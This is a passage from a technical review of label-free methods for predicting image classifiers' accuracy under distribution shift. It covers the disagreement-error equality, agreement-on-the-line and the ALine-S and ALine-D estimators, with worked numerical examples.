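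For the same reason, calibration is sufficient for the GDE but not necessary. Jiang and colleagues give an example with two classes in which the confidence in class 0 is 0.1 on half the inputs and 0.2 on the other half. The disagreement rates are 0.18 and 0.32, which average 0.25. If class 0 actually makes up 25% of the first half and none of the second, the ensemble is miscalibrated in both halves, but the errors are 0.30 and 0.20, which also average 0.25. A match between disagreement and error on a dataset therefore doesn't prove that the ensemble is calibrated there.

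### Why a single pair is enough

The theorem is about the average over all runs, but in practice one pair of networks gives a usable estimate. Jiang and colleagues call this surprising because an ensemble of two networks is badly calibrated, with a CACE above 0.42 in every row of the table.

The theorem's calibration condition applies to the ensemble of all possible runs, from which the pair is only a small sample. An ensemble of two can have only three confidence values, 0, 0.5 and 1. Adding up the deviations at these values shows that its CACE is exactly twice the share of inputs on which both networks are wrong. The value of 0.424 therefore means that both networks were wrong on about 21% of the images. The reported rates also imply that when the networks agreed, and so had confidence 1, they were right only about 83% of the time. Any two imperfect networks that share mistakes would look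 overconfident by this measure. We still need to explain why the disagreement rate of one random pair is so close to the average over all pairs.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the disagreement rates varied by only 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points around their averages, about as much as the errors did. Jiang and colleagues prove a bound on this variation. If the GDE holds and no pair disagrees on more than a fraction $\kappa$ of the sum of its two errors, then

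$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{disagreement}) \le 2\kappa^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\text{error}) + (4\kappa^2 - 1)\,(\text{expected error})^2.$$

The last term vanishes when $\kappa$ is one half, its smallest possible value, but the bound weakens quickly as $\kappa$ increases. With an expected error of 33.6% and $\kappa$ = 0.55, it allows a standard deviation of about 15 points, ten times the observed value. The paper presents this as a preliminary discussion and leaves the question open.

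Part of the answer may be that whether a network classifies one image correctly is nearly independent of whether it classifies another correctly. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained 60,000 networks of the same kind on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed. One test image was classified correctly by 36.2% of the networks, and another by 60.7%. If the two events were independent, 21.97% of the networks would get both images right, and 21.83% did. Jordan found only five pairs of test images that deviated from independence by more than 2%.

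When a network's mistakes on different images are independent, its test error averages many independent outcomes and so varies little between training runs. Under this assumption, the predicted standard deviation of the accuracy was 0.145 percentage points, and the measured one was 0.149. Jordan estimates that accuracy on the underlying distribution has about twenty times less variance than accuracy on the test set, so two long training runs with different seeds produce networks that are almost equally accurate on that distribution. If disagreements are also nearly independent across images, evaluating one pair of networks on thousands of images gives a precise estimate of the average disagreement rate.

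For two classes, Jordan derives the variance of the test error across repeated runs from their class-wise calibration. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of runs misclassify an image, that image contributes $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$ to the variance of the number of errors, which is half the disagreement rate on it. Calibration makes the average disagreement rate over the dataset equal to the error $e$, so the variance of the test error on $n$ images is $e/(2n)$. For an error of 18% on 10,000 images, the standard deviation is 0.3 percentage points.

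This explanation is incomplete. Independent mistakes on 10,000 test images can't produce a standard deviation above half a point, but the errors of Jiang and colleagues' networks varied by 1.5 to 2 points. Their networks, trained on fewer images, must have differed in quality as well. Jordan also found that the result fails for short training runs and when the test data come from a different distribution from the training data. In both cases the networks differ considerably in true accuracy, so a single pair is a less reliable sample, including under distribution shift, where an estimate of accuracy would be most useful.

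### Disagreement as predicted error

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, re-derived these results in ordinary probability notation, and the proof became much shorter. Let $\hat Y$ be the answer of a randomly chosen member, and consider two random confidences:

$$C = \tilde h_Y(X), \qquad \hat C = \tilde h_{\hat Y}(X).$$

$C$ is the ensemble's confidence in the true label, and $\hat C$ is its confidence in an answer drawn from its own members. The mean of $C$ is the expected accuracy of a member, and the mean of $\hat C$ is the expected agreement rate of two members. In the notation above, $C$ has density $a(q)$. A random member picks a class with probability equal to the ensemble's confidence in it, so $\hat C$ has density $q\,w(q)$. Class-aggregated calibration means that these densities are equal, so $C$ and $\hat C$ have the same mean.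 Expected accuracy therefore equals expected agreement, and the GDE follows.

On this reading, the CACE is the total absolute difference between two probability densities, so it can't exceed 2, whereas Jiang and colleagues gave the number of classes as its upper limit. The bound on the gap can also be halved. Both densities have total mass 1, so their signed differences sum to zero, and subtracting one half from every confidence value leaves the gap unchanged while reducing the largest weight from 1 to one half. For the CIFAR-10 networks that differ in everything, the halved bound is 0.022, much closer to the measured gap of 0.012.

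Kirsch and Gal's main theoretical point is that the expected disagreement rate, $1 - \mathrm{E}\big[\sum_k \tilde h_k(X)^2\big]$, is the ensemble's predicted error, meaning the error its members would have if the labels followed the ensemble's confidences. The GDE is therefore the claim that predicted error equals actual error, which is calibration averaged over the dataset. They consider class-aggregated calibration such a strong assumption that the equality follows almost at once.

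The formula does not require a second network. Any classifier that outputs class probabilities has a predicted error, and the theorem applies if the classifier is calibrated, as Jiang and colleagues note. In practice, a second training run helps because single networks are usually overconfident, whereas ensembles of independently trained networks tend to be well calibrated.

Kirsch and Gal also distinguish two sources of uncertainty that the predicted error combines. One is ambiguity in the data, as with a photo too blurred for anyone to classify, and the other is epistemic uncertainty, which more training data would reduce. If every network in an ensemble gives an image a 50% probability of being a cat and 50% of being a dog, the networks agree completely, but labels drawn from their probabilities would differ half the time. Jiang and colleagues keep only each network's top class, which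 removes this distinction, and all the remaining uncertainty appears as disagreement. On ID data, epistemic uncertainty is usually small, and the predicted error mainly reflects ambiguity. Under a distribution shift, epistemic uncertainty grows and the networks' confidences become less reliable.

### The circularity objection

Kirsch and Gal object that the argument is circular in practice. The theorem guarantees the estimate only if the ensemble is calibrated on the new data. Checking this requires labels for that data, and with those labels one could measure the error directly. Without them, one has to assume that calibration measured on old data carries over.

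They tested that assumption with 25 Wide-ResNets, which are ResNets with more channels per layer, trained on CIFAR-10. They evaluated the ensemble on the CIFAR-10 test set and on CINIC-10, which adds downscaled ImageNet images of the same ten classes. For each dataset, they started with only the images on which the ensemble's predicted error was low, then raised the threshold in steps to include images with more disagreement. At each step they computed the ECE, the CACE and a class-wise calibration error.

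All three measures worsened as the threshold rose on both CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10, and they were worse overall on CINIC-10. Calibration thus deteriorates on the images where the networks disagree, which matter most when estimating how much a model fails. Kirsch and Gal found the same pattern on ImageNet with an ensemble of five pretrained models, and on PACS with an ensemble of 25. They built the PACS ensemble by retraining only the last layer of pretrained networks on photos, and tested it on art, cartoons and sketches together. An ensemble that averaged its members' probabilities, instead of counting their top answers, was better calibrated, but its calibration also declined.

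The actual error changed more regularly than the calibration. As the threshold rose, the test error increased almost linearly with the predicted error, with an offset, and the gap between the two levelled off. Kirsch and Gal rejected the explanation that the curves flatten merely because few images have high disagreement, since on CINIC-10 the first group held 50,000 images and each later step added about 10,000 more. They conclude that the relationship between disagreement and error is real, but that the calibration measures do not explain it.

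The experiment casts more doubt on the theorem's guarantee than on disagreement as an estimate of error. The theorem needs calibration only over the dataset as a whole, so an ensemble can be miscalibrated on high-disagreement images and still have disagreement close to its error if the deviations largely cancel, as they did for networks trained on cartoons and tested on art. Nothing in the theory ensures this cancellation. The deviations did not cancel for networks trained on photos and tested on cartoons, so their disagreement did not match their error.

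Jiang and colleagues accepted the objection after seeing a preprint of the note, and added a caveat to the final version of their paper. They acknowledged that without prior knowledge that calibration holds, one would need labelled test data to verify that the CACE is small, which would "defeat the purpose" of the method. They added that it seems reasonable to take calibration for granted on ID data. Nagarajan, one of the paper's lead authors, had already noted in the dissertation *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) that the estimate has a guarantee only if one knows in advance that the training procedure produces well-calibrated ensembles.

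Neither side explains why ordinary training would produce a calibrated ensemble, or for which datasets it will. The disagreement rate therefore can't simply replace the error under a shift. The nearly linear relationship that Kirsch and Gal observed is weaker than equality, but it would be enough to estimate the error if we could find its slope and offset without OOD labels.

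## Agreement-on-the-line across hundreds of models

Baek and colleagues found a way to get such a slope and offset from unlabelled data. Whereas earlier work had compared disagreement with error on a single dataset, they compared the agreement of many pairs of networks on ID data with the same pairs' agreement on OOD data, then compared the result with the accuracy line.

### One point per network, one point per pair

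Most of the networks came from the collection that Miller and colleagues had trained to study accuracy. It includes 467 networks for CIFAR-10, 269 for Camelyon17, 161 for the FMoW satellite images and 157 for the iWildCam wildlife photos. Their architectures range from AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Some started from ImageNet weights and others from random weights. For ImageNet-V2, Baek and colleagues took about 50 pretrained networks from a public software package. They trained 36 more for RxRx1, which contains microscope images of cells and whose shift comes from differences between experimental batches. They examined more than 20 shifts and presented eight in detail.

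The plot for each shift has two sets of points. In the first, each point is a network, with its ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and its OOD accuracy on the vertical axis. In the second, each point is a pair of networks, with their ID agreement on the horizontal axis and their OOD agreement on the vertical. Only the accuracy points need OOD labels. The networks in a pair can differ in architecture, training settings and starting weights. All four rates are probit-scaled, and each set of points has its own fitted line. The 467 CIFAR-10 networks could form 108,811 pairs, so to keep the plots readable, the researchers drew only as many random pairs as there were networks.

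### Three properties

When the accuracies lay close to a line (R² of at least 0.95), the agreement rates did too, and the two lines had almost the same slope and intercept. When the accuracies followed a line only weakly (R² of 0.75 or less), so did the agreement rates. Baek and colleagues call this pattern agreement-on-the-line.

The table gives the fitted lines for the eight main shifts. The last column gives a 95% interval for the accuracy slope minus the agreement slope, from a resampling test described below.

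| OOD data | Slope: accuracy | Slope: agreement | Intercept: accuracy | Intercept: agreement | R²: accuracy | R²: agreement | Slope difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842 | 0.857 | −0.216 | −0.205 | 0.999 | 0.997 | −0.046 to 0.017 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768 | 0.839 | −0.287 | −0.226 | 0.999 | 0.996 | −0.120 to −0.030 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.946 | 0.972 | −0.309 | −0.274 | 0.997 | 0.993 | −0.072 to 0.061 |
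| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.834 | 0.870 | −0.228 | −0.239 | 0.995 | 0.996 | −0.077 to 0.053 |
| CIFAR-10 with snow | 0.762 | 0.766 | −0.289 | −0.266 | 0.974 | 0.974 | −0.067 to 0.047 |
| FMoW-WILDS | 0.952 | 0.954 | −0.163 | −0.121 | 0.998 | 0.995 | −0.042 to 0.030 |
| Camelyon17-WILDS | 0.373 | 0.381 | 0.046 | 0.075 | 0.263 | 0.226 | not tested |
| iWildCam-WILDS | 0.700 | 0.411 | −0.037 | −0.094 | 0.738 | 0.424 | not tested |

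Converted back to percentages, the agreement line's prediction for a network with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 88.6% on CIFAR-10.1, compared with 87.9% from the accuracy line. On the satellite images, the slopes are nearly identical, and the difference in intercepts changes the prediction by less than two percentage points at any level of accuracy. CIFAR-10.2 is the worst of the six strong cases, with 83.6% from the accuracy line and 87.6% from the agreement line.

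The slopes for Camelyon17 are also similar, 0.373 and 0.381, but this is of little use because each line explains only about a quarter of the variation. For a network with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals, the accuracy line predicts about 75% at the new one, but the networks that Miller and colleagues tested ranged from chance level to 95% there. A hospital that plotted agreement rates, which require no labels, would see similar scatter and know not to rely on the line.

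The pattern is weaker on the wildlife photos, where the slopes are far apart and the agreement line fits much worse than the accuracy line. Baek and colleagues pooled pretrained networks with networks trained from scratch, saying that both kinds followed the same trend in all eight shifts. But Miller and colleagues had found separate accuracy lines for the two kinds on this dataset, so pooling may explain some of the scatter.

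The cut-offs of 0.95 and 0.75 sort eight shifts into two groups, with none in between, but they have no theoretical meaning. On the further shifts in the appendix, the two lines gradually move closer together as R² rises.

These further shifts include other corruptions of the CIFAR-10 photos and two sets of ImageNet pictures with CIFAR-10 class names. Baek and colleagues also repeated the noise experiment that Miller and colleagues had used to test their Gaussian model. Noise with the same covariance as the photos gave a tighter agreement line than ordinary Gaussian noise, just as it had given a tighter accuracy line. So the noise covariance affected agreement in the way the Gaussian model predicts for accuracy, although the model doesn't cover agreement.

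One test beyond classification used 99 reading-comprehension models trained on questions about Wikipedia passages and evaluated on questions about Amazon reviews. The usual score for this task is F1, which measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct answer. To get an agreement rate for two models, the researchers treated one model's answers as correct and scored the other against them, then swapped the models and averaged the two scores. The agreement line had an R² of 0.94.

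### The resampling test

Baek and colleagues tested whether differences between the two fitted slopes could be due to the choice of networks. For each of the six strong shifts, they drew 1,000 random subsets of ten networks, fitted both lines to each subset and recorded the difference between the slopes. If the middle 95% of these differences included zero, they did not reject the hypothesis that the slopes are equal.

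Zero was inside the interval for five shifts. The exception was CIFAR-10.2, where the agreement slope was reliably steeper, by between 0.030 and 0.120.

The test would usually miss a real slope difference of a few hundredths, because ten networks determine a slope only roughly and the intervals are 0.06 to 0.13 wide. It also does not cover the intercepts. The agreement line is steeper in all six shifts, though by only 0.002 on the satellite images, which suggests that the lines are close but not identical. Four of the six shifts use the same CIFAR-10 networks, so this evidence is weaker than six independent results would be. At high accuracy, the agreement line tends to lie slightly above the accuracy line and so overestimate out-of-distribution accuracy.

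### Why the equality of disagreement and error does not explain it

Accuracy-on-the-line does not imply that agreement follows the same line. The accuracy line determines the accuracies of two networks, but their agreement also depends on how much their mistakes overlap. For the agreement line to match, agreement must fall under the shift at about the same rate as accuracy. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) points out that this requires the networks' OOD errors to be sufficiently decorrelated.

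The generalization disagreement equality (GDE) does not supply the missing step, because it concerns repeated runs of one training procedure. The pairs in the plots mostly combine different architectures and training settings, and their agreement does not equal their accuracy. If it did on both the ID and OOD data, each agreement point would also be an accuracy point and the lines would have to coincide.

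The two regularities are still related. Suppose the accuracies and the agreement rates follow exactly the same line with slope $a$. For a pair of networks, define the gap as their average probit-scaled accuracy minus their probit-scaled agreement. Subtracting the equation for agreement from the equation for accuracy removes the intercept and leaves

$$\text{gap}_{OOD} = a \times \text{gap}_{ID}.$$

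A pair with an ID gap of zero also has an OOD gap of zero, so it satisfies the GDE both before and after the shift. A pair with a nonzero ID gap can still lie on the line. For example, two networks might each be 95% accurate on CIFAR-10 and agree on 93% of the images. If accuracy and agreement share the CIFAR-10.1 accuracy line, both networks have an OOD accuracy of 87.9% and their OOD agreement is 84.8%. Agreement would then underestimate accuracy by two points before the shift and three points after it, even though the pair lies exactly on the line.

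Baek and colleagues plotted the ID gap against the OOD gap for 468 random pairs of CIFAR-10 networks, with CIFAR-10.1 as the OOD data. The gaps fell on a line, as the formula predicts, but for most pairs neither gap was close to zero.

The formula also shows that agreement-on-the-line can't hold everywhere. For the pretrained networks that Jiang and colleagues trained on photos, agreement was within one percentage point of accuracy on new photos but 46 points above it on cartoons. If agreement and accuracy followed the same line with an ordinary slope, the gap between them could not grow that much.

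Checkpoints of a single training run are an even harder case. They have a common history and might be expected to share many mistakes, so there is no reason for their agreement to equal their accuracy. Baek and colleagues trained one ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 for 150 epochs (passes through the training data) and saved its predictions every five epochs. They also saved the predictions of a ResNet50 after every epoch of training on ImageNet. They then computed the agreement of every pair of checkpoints. The agreement line still closely matched the accuracy line, for CIFAR-10.1 in the first experiment and for ImageNet-V2 in the second.

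High accuracy alone does not explain why the two lines nearly coincide. Agreement with a perfect classifier is the same as accuracy, so the lines would nearly coincide if one network in each pair were nearly perfect. But pairs of poor networks lay on the agreement line just as good pairs did, although better pairs had smaller gaps between agreement and accuracy.

There is also direct evidence that agreement can track OOD accuracy without calibration. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of methods for predicting OOD performance, compares the CACE on ImageNet with the CACE on two shifted datasets, RxRx1 and ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of ImageNet classes. The CACE was much higher on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet, and much higher still on RxRx1. Yet the rank correlation between agreement and accuracy, which is 1 when both put the models in the same order, was higher on RxRx1 (0.979)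 than on ImageNet-R (0.926). If the usefulness of agreement depended on calibration, the correlation should have been lower on RxRx1. However, this comparison covers only two datasets, and ranking models correctly is easier than estimating their accuracy.

### Other kinds of classifier

On the shift from CIFAR-10 to foggy photos, Baek and colleagues found that neural networks and several older kinds of model all lay on one accuracy line. The older kinds were linear models such as logistic and ridge regression, kernel machines, nearest-neighbour classifiers, random forests (which combine many decision trees), AdaBoost (which combines many weak classifiers) and random features (a fixed random transformation of the image followed by a trained linear classifier).

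The agreement lines differed between model families. The researchers paired each model with others from its own family and fitted a line to each family's agreement rates. For several of the older families, on several shifts, the points still lay close to a line, but only the neural networks' agreement line matched the slope and intercept of the accuracy line. The networks also came closest on CIFAR-10.2 and the satellite images. Random features were next closest, with a similar slope on some shifts, including CIFAR-10.2.

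The check can therefore mislead when there are no labels. The agreement rates of random forests, for example, could lie close to a line that gives the wrong accuracy for every model. A high R² supports the estimate only if there is another reason to expect the agreement and accuracy lines to match. For Baek and colleagues, that reason was that the models were neural networks. They concluded that something about neural networks makes the two lines coincide and left the explanation to future work.

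The claim that matching lines are special to neural networks was probably too broad. In 2024, *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, by a group that included Baek, reported matching lines for linear classifiers trained on the features of CLIP, a large network pretrained on images and text. The linear models in the original study used raw pixels. The 2024 result shows that the lines can match when the trained classifier is linear. It doesn't show that the lines match for models that use no neural network, because the CLIP features come from one.

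### What a study of existing models can show

The study is observational. Nobody chose the networks for how much they agree, since most already existed for another purpose, so a lucky selection is less likely. The networks are varied enough to reject explanations that need a single architecture or a calibrated ensemble. But they differ from the older classifiers in many ways at once, including features, training algorithm and randomness in training, so the study cannot isolate a cause.

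Agreement-on-the-line is also not guaranteed to hold on a new shift. The agreement line is computed without labels, so its match with the accuracy line depends on how labels behave in the shifts that people have collected, and no one can tell from agreement rates alone when that behavior changes. Baek and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the phenomenon is universal.

The study sorts shifts by the strength of the accuracy line and then looks at agreement, but a user without labels has to infer a strong accuracy line from a strong agreement line. That inference would fail on a shift where agreement falls close to a line and accuracy does not. None of the eight main shifts showed this pattern, but six strong cases and two weak ones are a small sample for a general rule, even with the appendix results.

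Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, came closer to an experiment by using seven published methods to adjust networks of more than 40 architectures on the unlabelled OOD data during testing. One method, TENT, updates a network's normalization layers to make its predictions less uncertain. On Camelyon17, it raised the R² of the accuracy line from 0.33 to 0.97 and that of the agreement line from 0.15 to 0.97. On CIFAR-10 photos with Gaussian noise, the two R² values rose from 0.39 and 0.18 to 1.0. The slopes and intercepts of the two lines matched on all nine types of shift tested.

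This study kept the data fixed and varied the networks, and the two linear trends became strong together. That is better evidence of a common cause than a survey of different datasets, although three of the original study's four authors also worked on this one.

That cause remains unsettled. Kim and colleagues found that after adaptation, the shift does little more than change the scale of the features in the network's last layer, and under that condition the Gaussian model predicts an accuracy line. They did not look for a corresponding condition for agreement, and noted that theory about the agreement line was scarce. In *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023) proved for a simplified kind of network that the two lines can have the same slope but different intercepts, so a matching slope would not always be enough to recover the accuracy.

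## How the agreement line yields an accuracy estimate

Baek and colleagues built two estimation algorithms, ALine-S and ALine-D, which rely on the agreement line nearly matching the accuracy line. Both fit a line to agreement rates, which can be computed without labels, and use it as the accuracy line.

### Data and line fitting

The user needs several networks trained for the same task, a set of labelled ID inputs that none of them trained on, and a set of unlabelled OOD inputs. The algorithms use only each network's top class for each input, so the user can run every network once on both sets and work from the stored predictions. The user needs the labels only to measure each network's ID accuracy.

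With $n$ networks there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. For each pair, the user counts matching answers on the ID inputs and on the OOD inputs and replaces both rates by their probits. Ordinary least squares then gives the slope and intercept:

$$\hat a, \hat b = \arg\min_{a,b} \sum_{i<j}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Agr}_{OOD}(h_i,h_j)) - a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Agr}_{ID}(h_i,h_j)) - b\Big)^2.$$

As an invented example, take three networks with ID accuracies of 95%, 90% and 85% and the following agreement rates.

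| Pair | ID agreement | Its probit | OOD agreement | Its probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.91 | 1.341 | 0.780 | 0.772 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.88 | 1.175 | 0.739 | 0.640 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.84 | 0.994 | 0.690 | 0.496 |

The fitted line has a slope of 0.798 and an intercept of −0.297, and the three points lie almost exactly on it.

### ALine-S

ALine-S, the simpler algorithm, puts each network's ID accuracy into the fitted line:

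$$\widehat{\mathrm{Acc}}_{OOD}(h) = \Phi\big(\hat a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{Acc}_{ID}(h)) + \hat b\big).$$

For network 1, the probit of 95% is 1.645. Multiplying by 0.798 and subtracting 0.297 gives 1.015, which is the probit of 84.5%. The table compares the three estimates with naive agreement, which uses a pair's OOD agreement rate as an estimate of the pair's average accuracy. The last column averages the agreement rates of each network's two pairs to give one figure per network.

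| Network | ID accuracy | ALine-S estimate | Naive agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 84.5% | 76.0% |
| 2 | 90% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 3 | 85% | 70.2% | 71.5% |

Naive agreement estimates network 1's accuracy more than eight points lower than ALine-S does, and network 3's slightly higher. Its estimates are closer together because each agreement rate depends on the quality of both networks in the pair. It also ignores the gap between agreement and accuracy in the ID data, where networks 1 and 2 agree on 91% of the inputs but have an average accuracy of 92.5%.

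Two later papers print the formula with probits missing. The appendix of *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* multiplies the raw ID accuracy by the slope and adds the intercept, which would give network 1 an OOD accuracy of 46%. The algorithm listing in Kim and colleagues omits only the inner probit, which would give 68%. These are presumably notation slips, since both papers report small errors for the method on shifts where the line holds.

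Any error in the measured ID accuracy also carries over to the OOD estimate, and at high accuracy the line magnifies it. If network 1's ID accuracy were 96% instead of 95%, its estimated OOD accuracy would rise by nearly two points. With 500 labelled ID images, a measured accuracy of 95% has a standard error of about one point. This makes the OOD estimate uncertain by about two points, even if the line is exactly right, and more OOD images would not reduce that uncertainty.

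The ID set can be fairly small. Kim and colleagues applied the algorithms to networks adapted to the OOD data during testing, using random subsets of the ID data that ranged from 50% down to 1% of its full size, with ten subsets at each size. On corrupted CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photos, 5% of the data gave nearly the same precision as 50%. They note that the method is unsuitable for users who have no ID data, for instance because of privacy rules.

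### ALine-D

ALine-S gives two networks with the same ID accuracy the same OOD estimate, even if one of them is far less accurate on the new data. This happens because a network's own OOD predictions affect its estimate only through the fitted line, whereas ALine-D uses them directly.

Write $q_i$ for the probit of network $i$'s ID accuracy, which is known, and $p_i$ for the probit of its OOD accuracy, which is not. If the accuracies follow a line with slope $a$ and intercept $b$, averaging the equation over two networks gives

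$$\tfrac12(p_i + p_j) = a\cdot\tfrac12(q_i+q_j) + b.$$

Let $g^{ID}_{ij}$ and $g^{OOD}_{ij}$ be the probits of the pair's agreement rates. If agreement follows the same line, then $b = g^{OOD}_{ij} - a\,g^{ID}_{ij}$. Substituting this for $b$ gives

$$\tfrac12(p_i + p_j) = g^{OOD}_{ij} + a\Big(\tfrac12(q_i+q_j) - g^{ID}_{ij}\Big).$$

Every term on the right side of the equation can be measured without OOD labels. The bracketed term is the pair's ID gap between accuracy and agreement. The equation adds this gap, multiplied by the slope, to OOD agreement, which is also the starting point for naive agreement. The equation is the previous section's relation between ID and OOD gaps, solved for the unknown OOD accuracies.

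For networks 1 and 2, the average ID accuracy probit is (1.645 + 1.282)/2 = 1.463, which exceeds the ID agreement probit of 1.341 by 0.122. Multiplying this gap by the slope gives 0.098, and adding the OOD agreement probit of 0.772 gives 0.870. The ALine-S estimates for the two networks have probits 1.015 and 0.725, which also average 0.870, as the equation requires.

The other two pairs give averages of 0.772 and 0.627. Adding the two equations that contain network 1 and subtracting the third gives $p_1$ = 0.870 + 0.772 − 0.627 = 1.015, which again corresponds to an accuracy of 84.5%. The estimates for networks 2 and 3 are 76.6% and 70.2%. The two algorithms' estimates match here because the agreement rates lie so close to their line.

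ALine-D needs at least three networks. Two networks form one pair, which gives one equation for two unknowns. That equation determines the average of the unknowns but not their individual values. One pair also gives only one point, which is not enough to determine a line. Three networks give three equations for three unknowns. With more networks there are more equations than unknowns (190 equations for 20 networks), and the equations usually conflict slightly. ALine-D then takes the values of $p_i$ that minimize the sum of squared differences between the two sides of each equation.

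Solving this least-squares problem shows how the two algorithms differ. Let $r_{ij}$ be the vertical distance of a pair's point above the fitted agreement line, negative if the point is below it. Then

$$p_i = \big(\hat a\,q_i + \hat b\big) + \frac{2}{n-2}\sum_{j\neq i} r_{ij}.$$

The expression in parentheses is the probit of the ALine-S estimate. ALine-D shifts it by about twice the average distance between the network's pairs and the line. Suppose ALine-S estimates 80% accuracy for one of 20 networks, but the network's pairs lie on average 0.1 below the agreement line, in probit units, because it disagrees with the others unusually often on the OOD data. ALine-D lowers the estimate to about 74%.

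The correction helps if a network's unusual level of disagreement with the others comes from unusual mistakes, but hurts if it has another cause, such as features the networks share. In the main comparison by Baek and colleagues, ALine-D was at least as accurate as ALine-S on all ten shifts. Its largest gain was on Camelyon17, where it reduced the mean absolute error (MAE) from 8.3 to 5.5 percentage points. On fine-tuned models, however, *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* reports a smaller error for ALine-S on 12 of 16 datasets. On the satellite images, the average error was 7% of the true accuracy for ALine-S and 14% for ALine-D. Without OOD labels, a user can't tell which algorithm to prefer.

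Baek and colleagues also tested the ALine-D equation on each pair of their 467 CIFAR-10 networks. After the correction for the ID gap, the two sides of the equation were nearly equal, no matter how far plain agreement had been from accuracy.

### What the goodness of fit tests

Before trusting either estimate, a user can check how well the agreement line fits. If the points scatter around it, accuracy probably doesn't follow a line either, and the user should discard the estimates. Baek and colleagues call this a "sanity check" and present it as their method's main advantage over methods that don't indicate when they fail. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* applied the check by excluding every shift on which the agreement line had an R² of 0.95 or less.

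On the datasets that passed, ALine-D's average error ranged from 0.6% to 17.8% of the true score. On the twelve shifts that failed, it ranged from 10% to 74% and was above 20% on all but one. The rule therefore separated good estimates from bad ones quite well, but R² was much less useful for predicting how large the error would be. Among the shifts that failed, Camelyon17 had the lowest R², 0.59, but also the smallest error, while blurred CIFAR-100 photos had an R² of 0.93 and an error of 66%.

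Errors on a rejected shift also depend on which networks are in the set. On Camelyon17, Kim and colleagues found an MAE of 13.5 points for ALine-D before adapting their networks, more than twice the MAE Baek and colleagues found with a different set.

The check measures whether the agreement rates lie on a line. The estimate also relies on the accuracies lying on the same line, which the check does not test. Suppose that in the worked example the accuracy line has the same slope as the agreement line but an intercept of −0.5. Network 1's OOD accuracy would then be 79%, but the agreement rates would not change, so the fit would still be nearly perfect and both algorithms would still give 84.5%.

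The gap between the lines is usually smaller than this, but it does occur. On CIFAR-10.2, where the agreement line had an R² of 0.996, both algorithms' estimates were off by 3.9 points on average. Estimates for fine-tuned models can be much worse when the agreement line fits well but lies too close to the diagonal.

R² depends on how widely the networks' agreement rates are spread. If all the networks are about equally good, their points form a small cluster and even a correct line explains little of the variation. The fine-tuning study therefore trained its models for different lengths of time to spread out their ID accuracies. When the networks are nearly identical, a low R² may be due more to their similarity than to the shift.

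The check is nearly useless with very few networks. Three networks give only three points, and R² exceeds 0.95 about one time in seven even when those points are drawn from a normal distribution in which the two rates are unrelated. The worked example passes with an R² of almost 1, but that would be weak evidence even if the numbers were real.

A good fit also justifies choosing the network with the best ID accuracy. Kim and colleagues used this to choose settings for the adaptation method TENT. On corrupted CIFAR-10 photos, the chosen network was on average 0.36 points less accurate than the best one. On corrupted ImageNet photos, the average shortfall was 4 points. It reached 9.7 points when they varied the learning rate, because networks adapted with very small learning rates did not lie on the line.

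### Checkpoints and small collections

Comparing stored answers takes little compute, even for thousands of pairs of networks. Most of the work is in obtaining the networks, and a hospital that wants to evaluate one model will not want to train dozens more.

Instead of training several networks independently, one can save copies of a single network during training. Baek and colleagues applied ALine-D to the ResNet18 and ResNet50 checkpoints from their study of the agreement line. The mean absolute error was 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 points on ImageNet-V2, compared with 1.11 and 2.06 points for independently trained networks.

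They describe the checkpoint results as only slightly worse, though the errors are nearly twice as large. An estimate within four points would still be useful to a hospital facing a possible 20-point drop in accuracy. The comparison is inexact because the errors are averaged over different sets of networks. The checkpoint averages include early, weak versions of the network, so they do not give the error for the finished version that a user would deploy. Each result also comes from a single training run.

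Checkpoints are useful because their accuracies are naturally spread out, since a network improves as it trains, but only someone who controls the training or receives the saved copies can use them. A user who has only the finished model can use it alongside existing networks for the same task. Baek and colleagues did this with a newly trained ResNet18 and 29 pretrained networks from the CIFAR-10 collection. Across all types and severities of corruption, the estimates for the new network had an R² of 0.974 with its true accuracy.

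In the appendix, they also measured how many networks ALine-D needs. They drew random sets of 3 to 463 networks for CIFAR-10.1 and foggy CIFAR-10 photos, and of 3 to 48 for ImageNet-V2, and averaged the error over three draws at each size. On CIFAR-10.1, the error fell quickly as the first networks were added. On ImageNet-V2, it fell slowly from about 2.5 points. On the foggy photos, it was below 1.8 points from the start and did not improve with more networks. They concluded that fewer than 15 networks are enough when agreement-on-the-line holds.

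This condition is important because a user must use the same networks to check that the line fits. Three networks may give a good estimate on average, but with so few it is hard to tell when the estimate is bad. Averages over three draws also don't show how far off an unlucky set can be.

Mixing architectures improved the estimates on some datasets but not all. With 20 networks, ALine-D was more accurate on CIFAR-10.1 and the foggy photos when the architectures varied than when all 20 were PreActResNet18s, a variant of ResNet18. On the satellite images, ten DenseNet121 networks gave better estimates than ten networks of different architectures. Baek and colleagues averaged these results over ten random draws, so chance is a less likely explanation, but they do not say why the satellite images differ.

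## Comparisons with other label-free estimators

ALine needs several networks. Most other label-free estimators need only one, and they estimate that network's accuracy from the probabilities it assigns to the classes. Here, the network's confidence in an answer is the largest of these probabilities, whereas the ensemble confidence defined earlier is a share of votes.

### How the rivals work

Average confidence (AC) is the mean of a network's confidence over the OOD inputs. It equals the accuracy if the network is calibrated on those inputs, and it requires no ID data.

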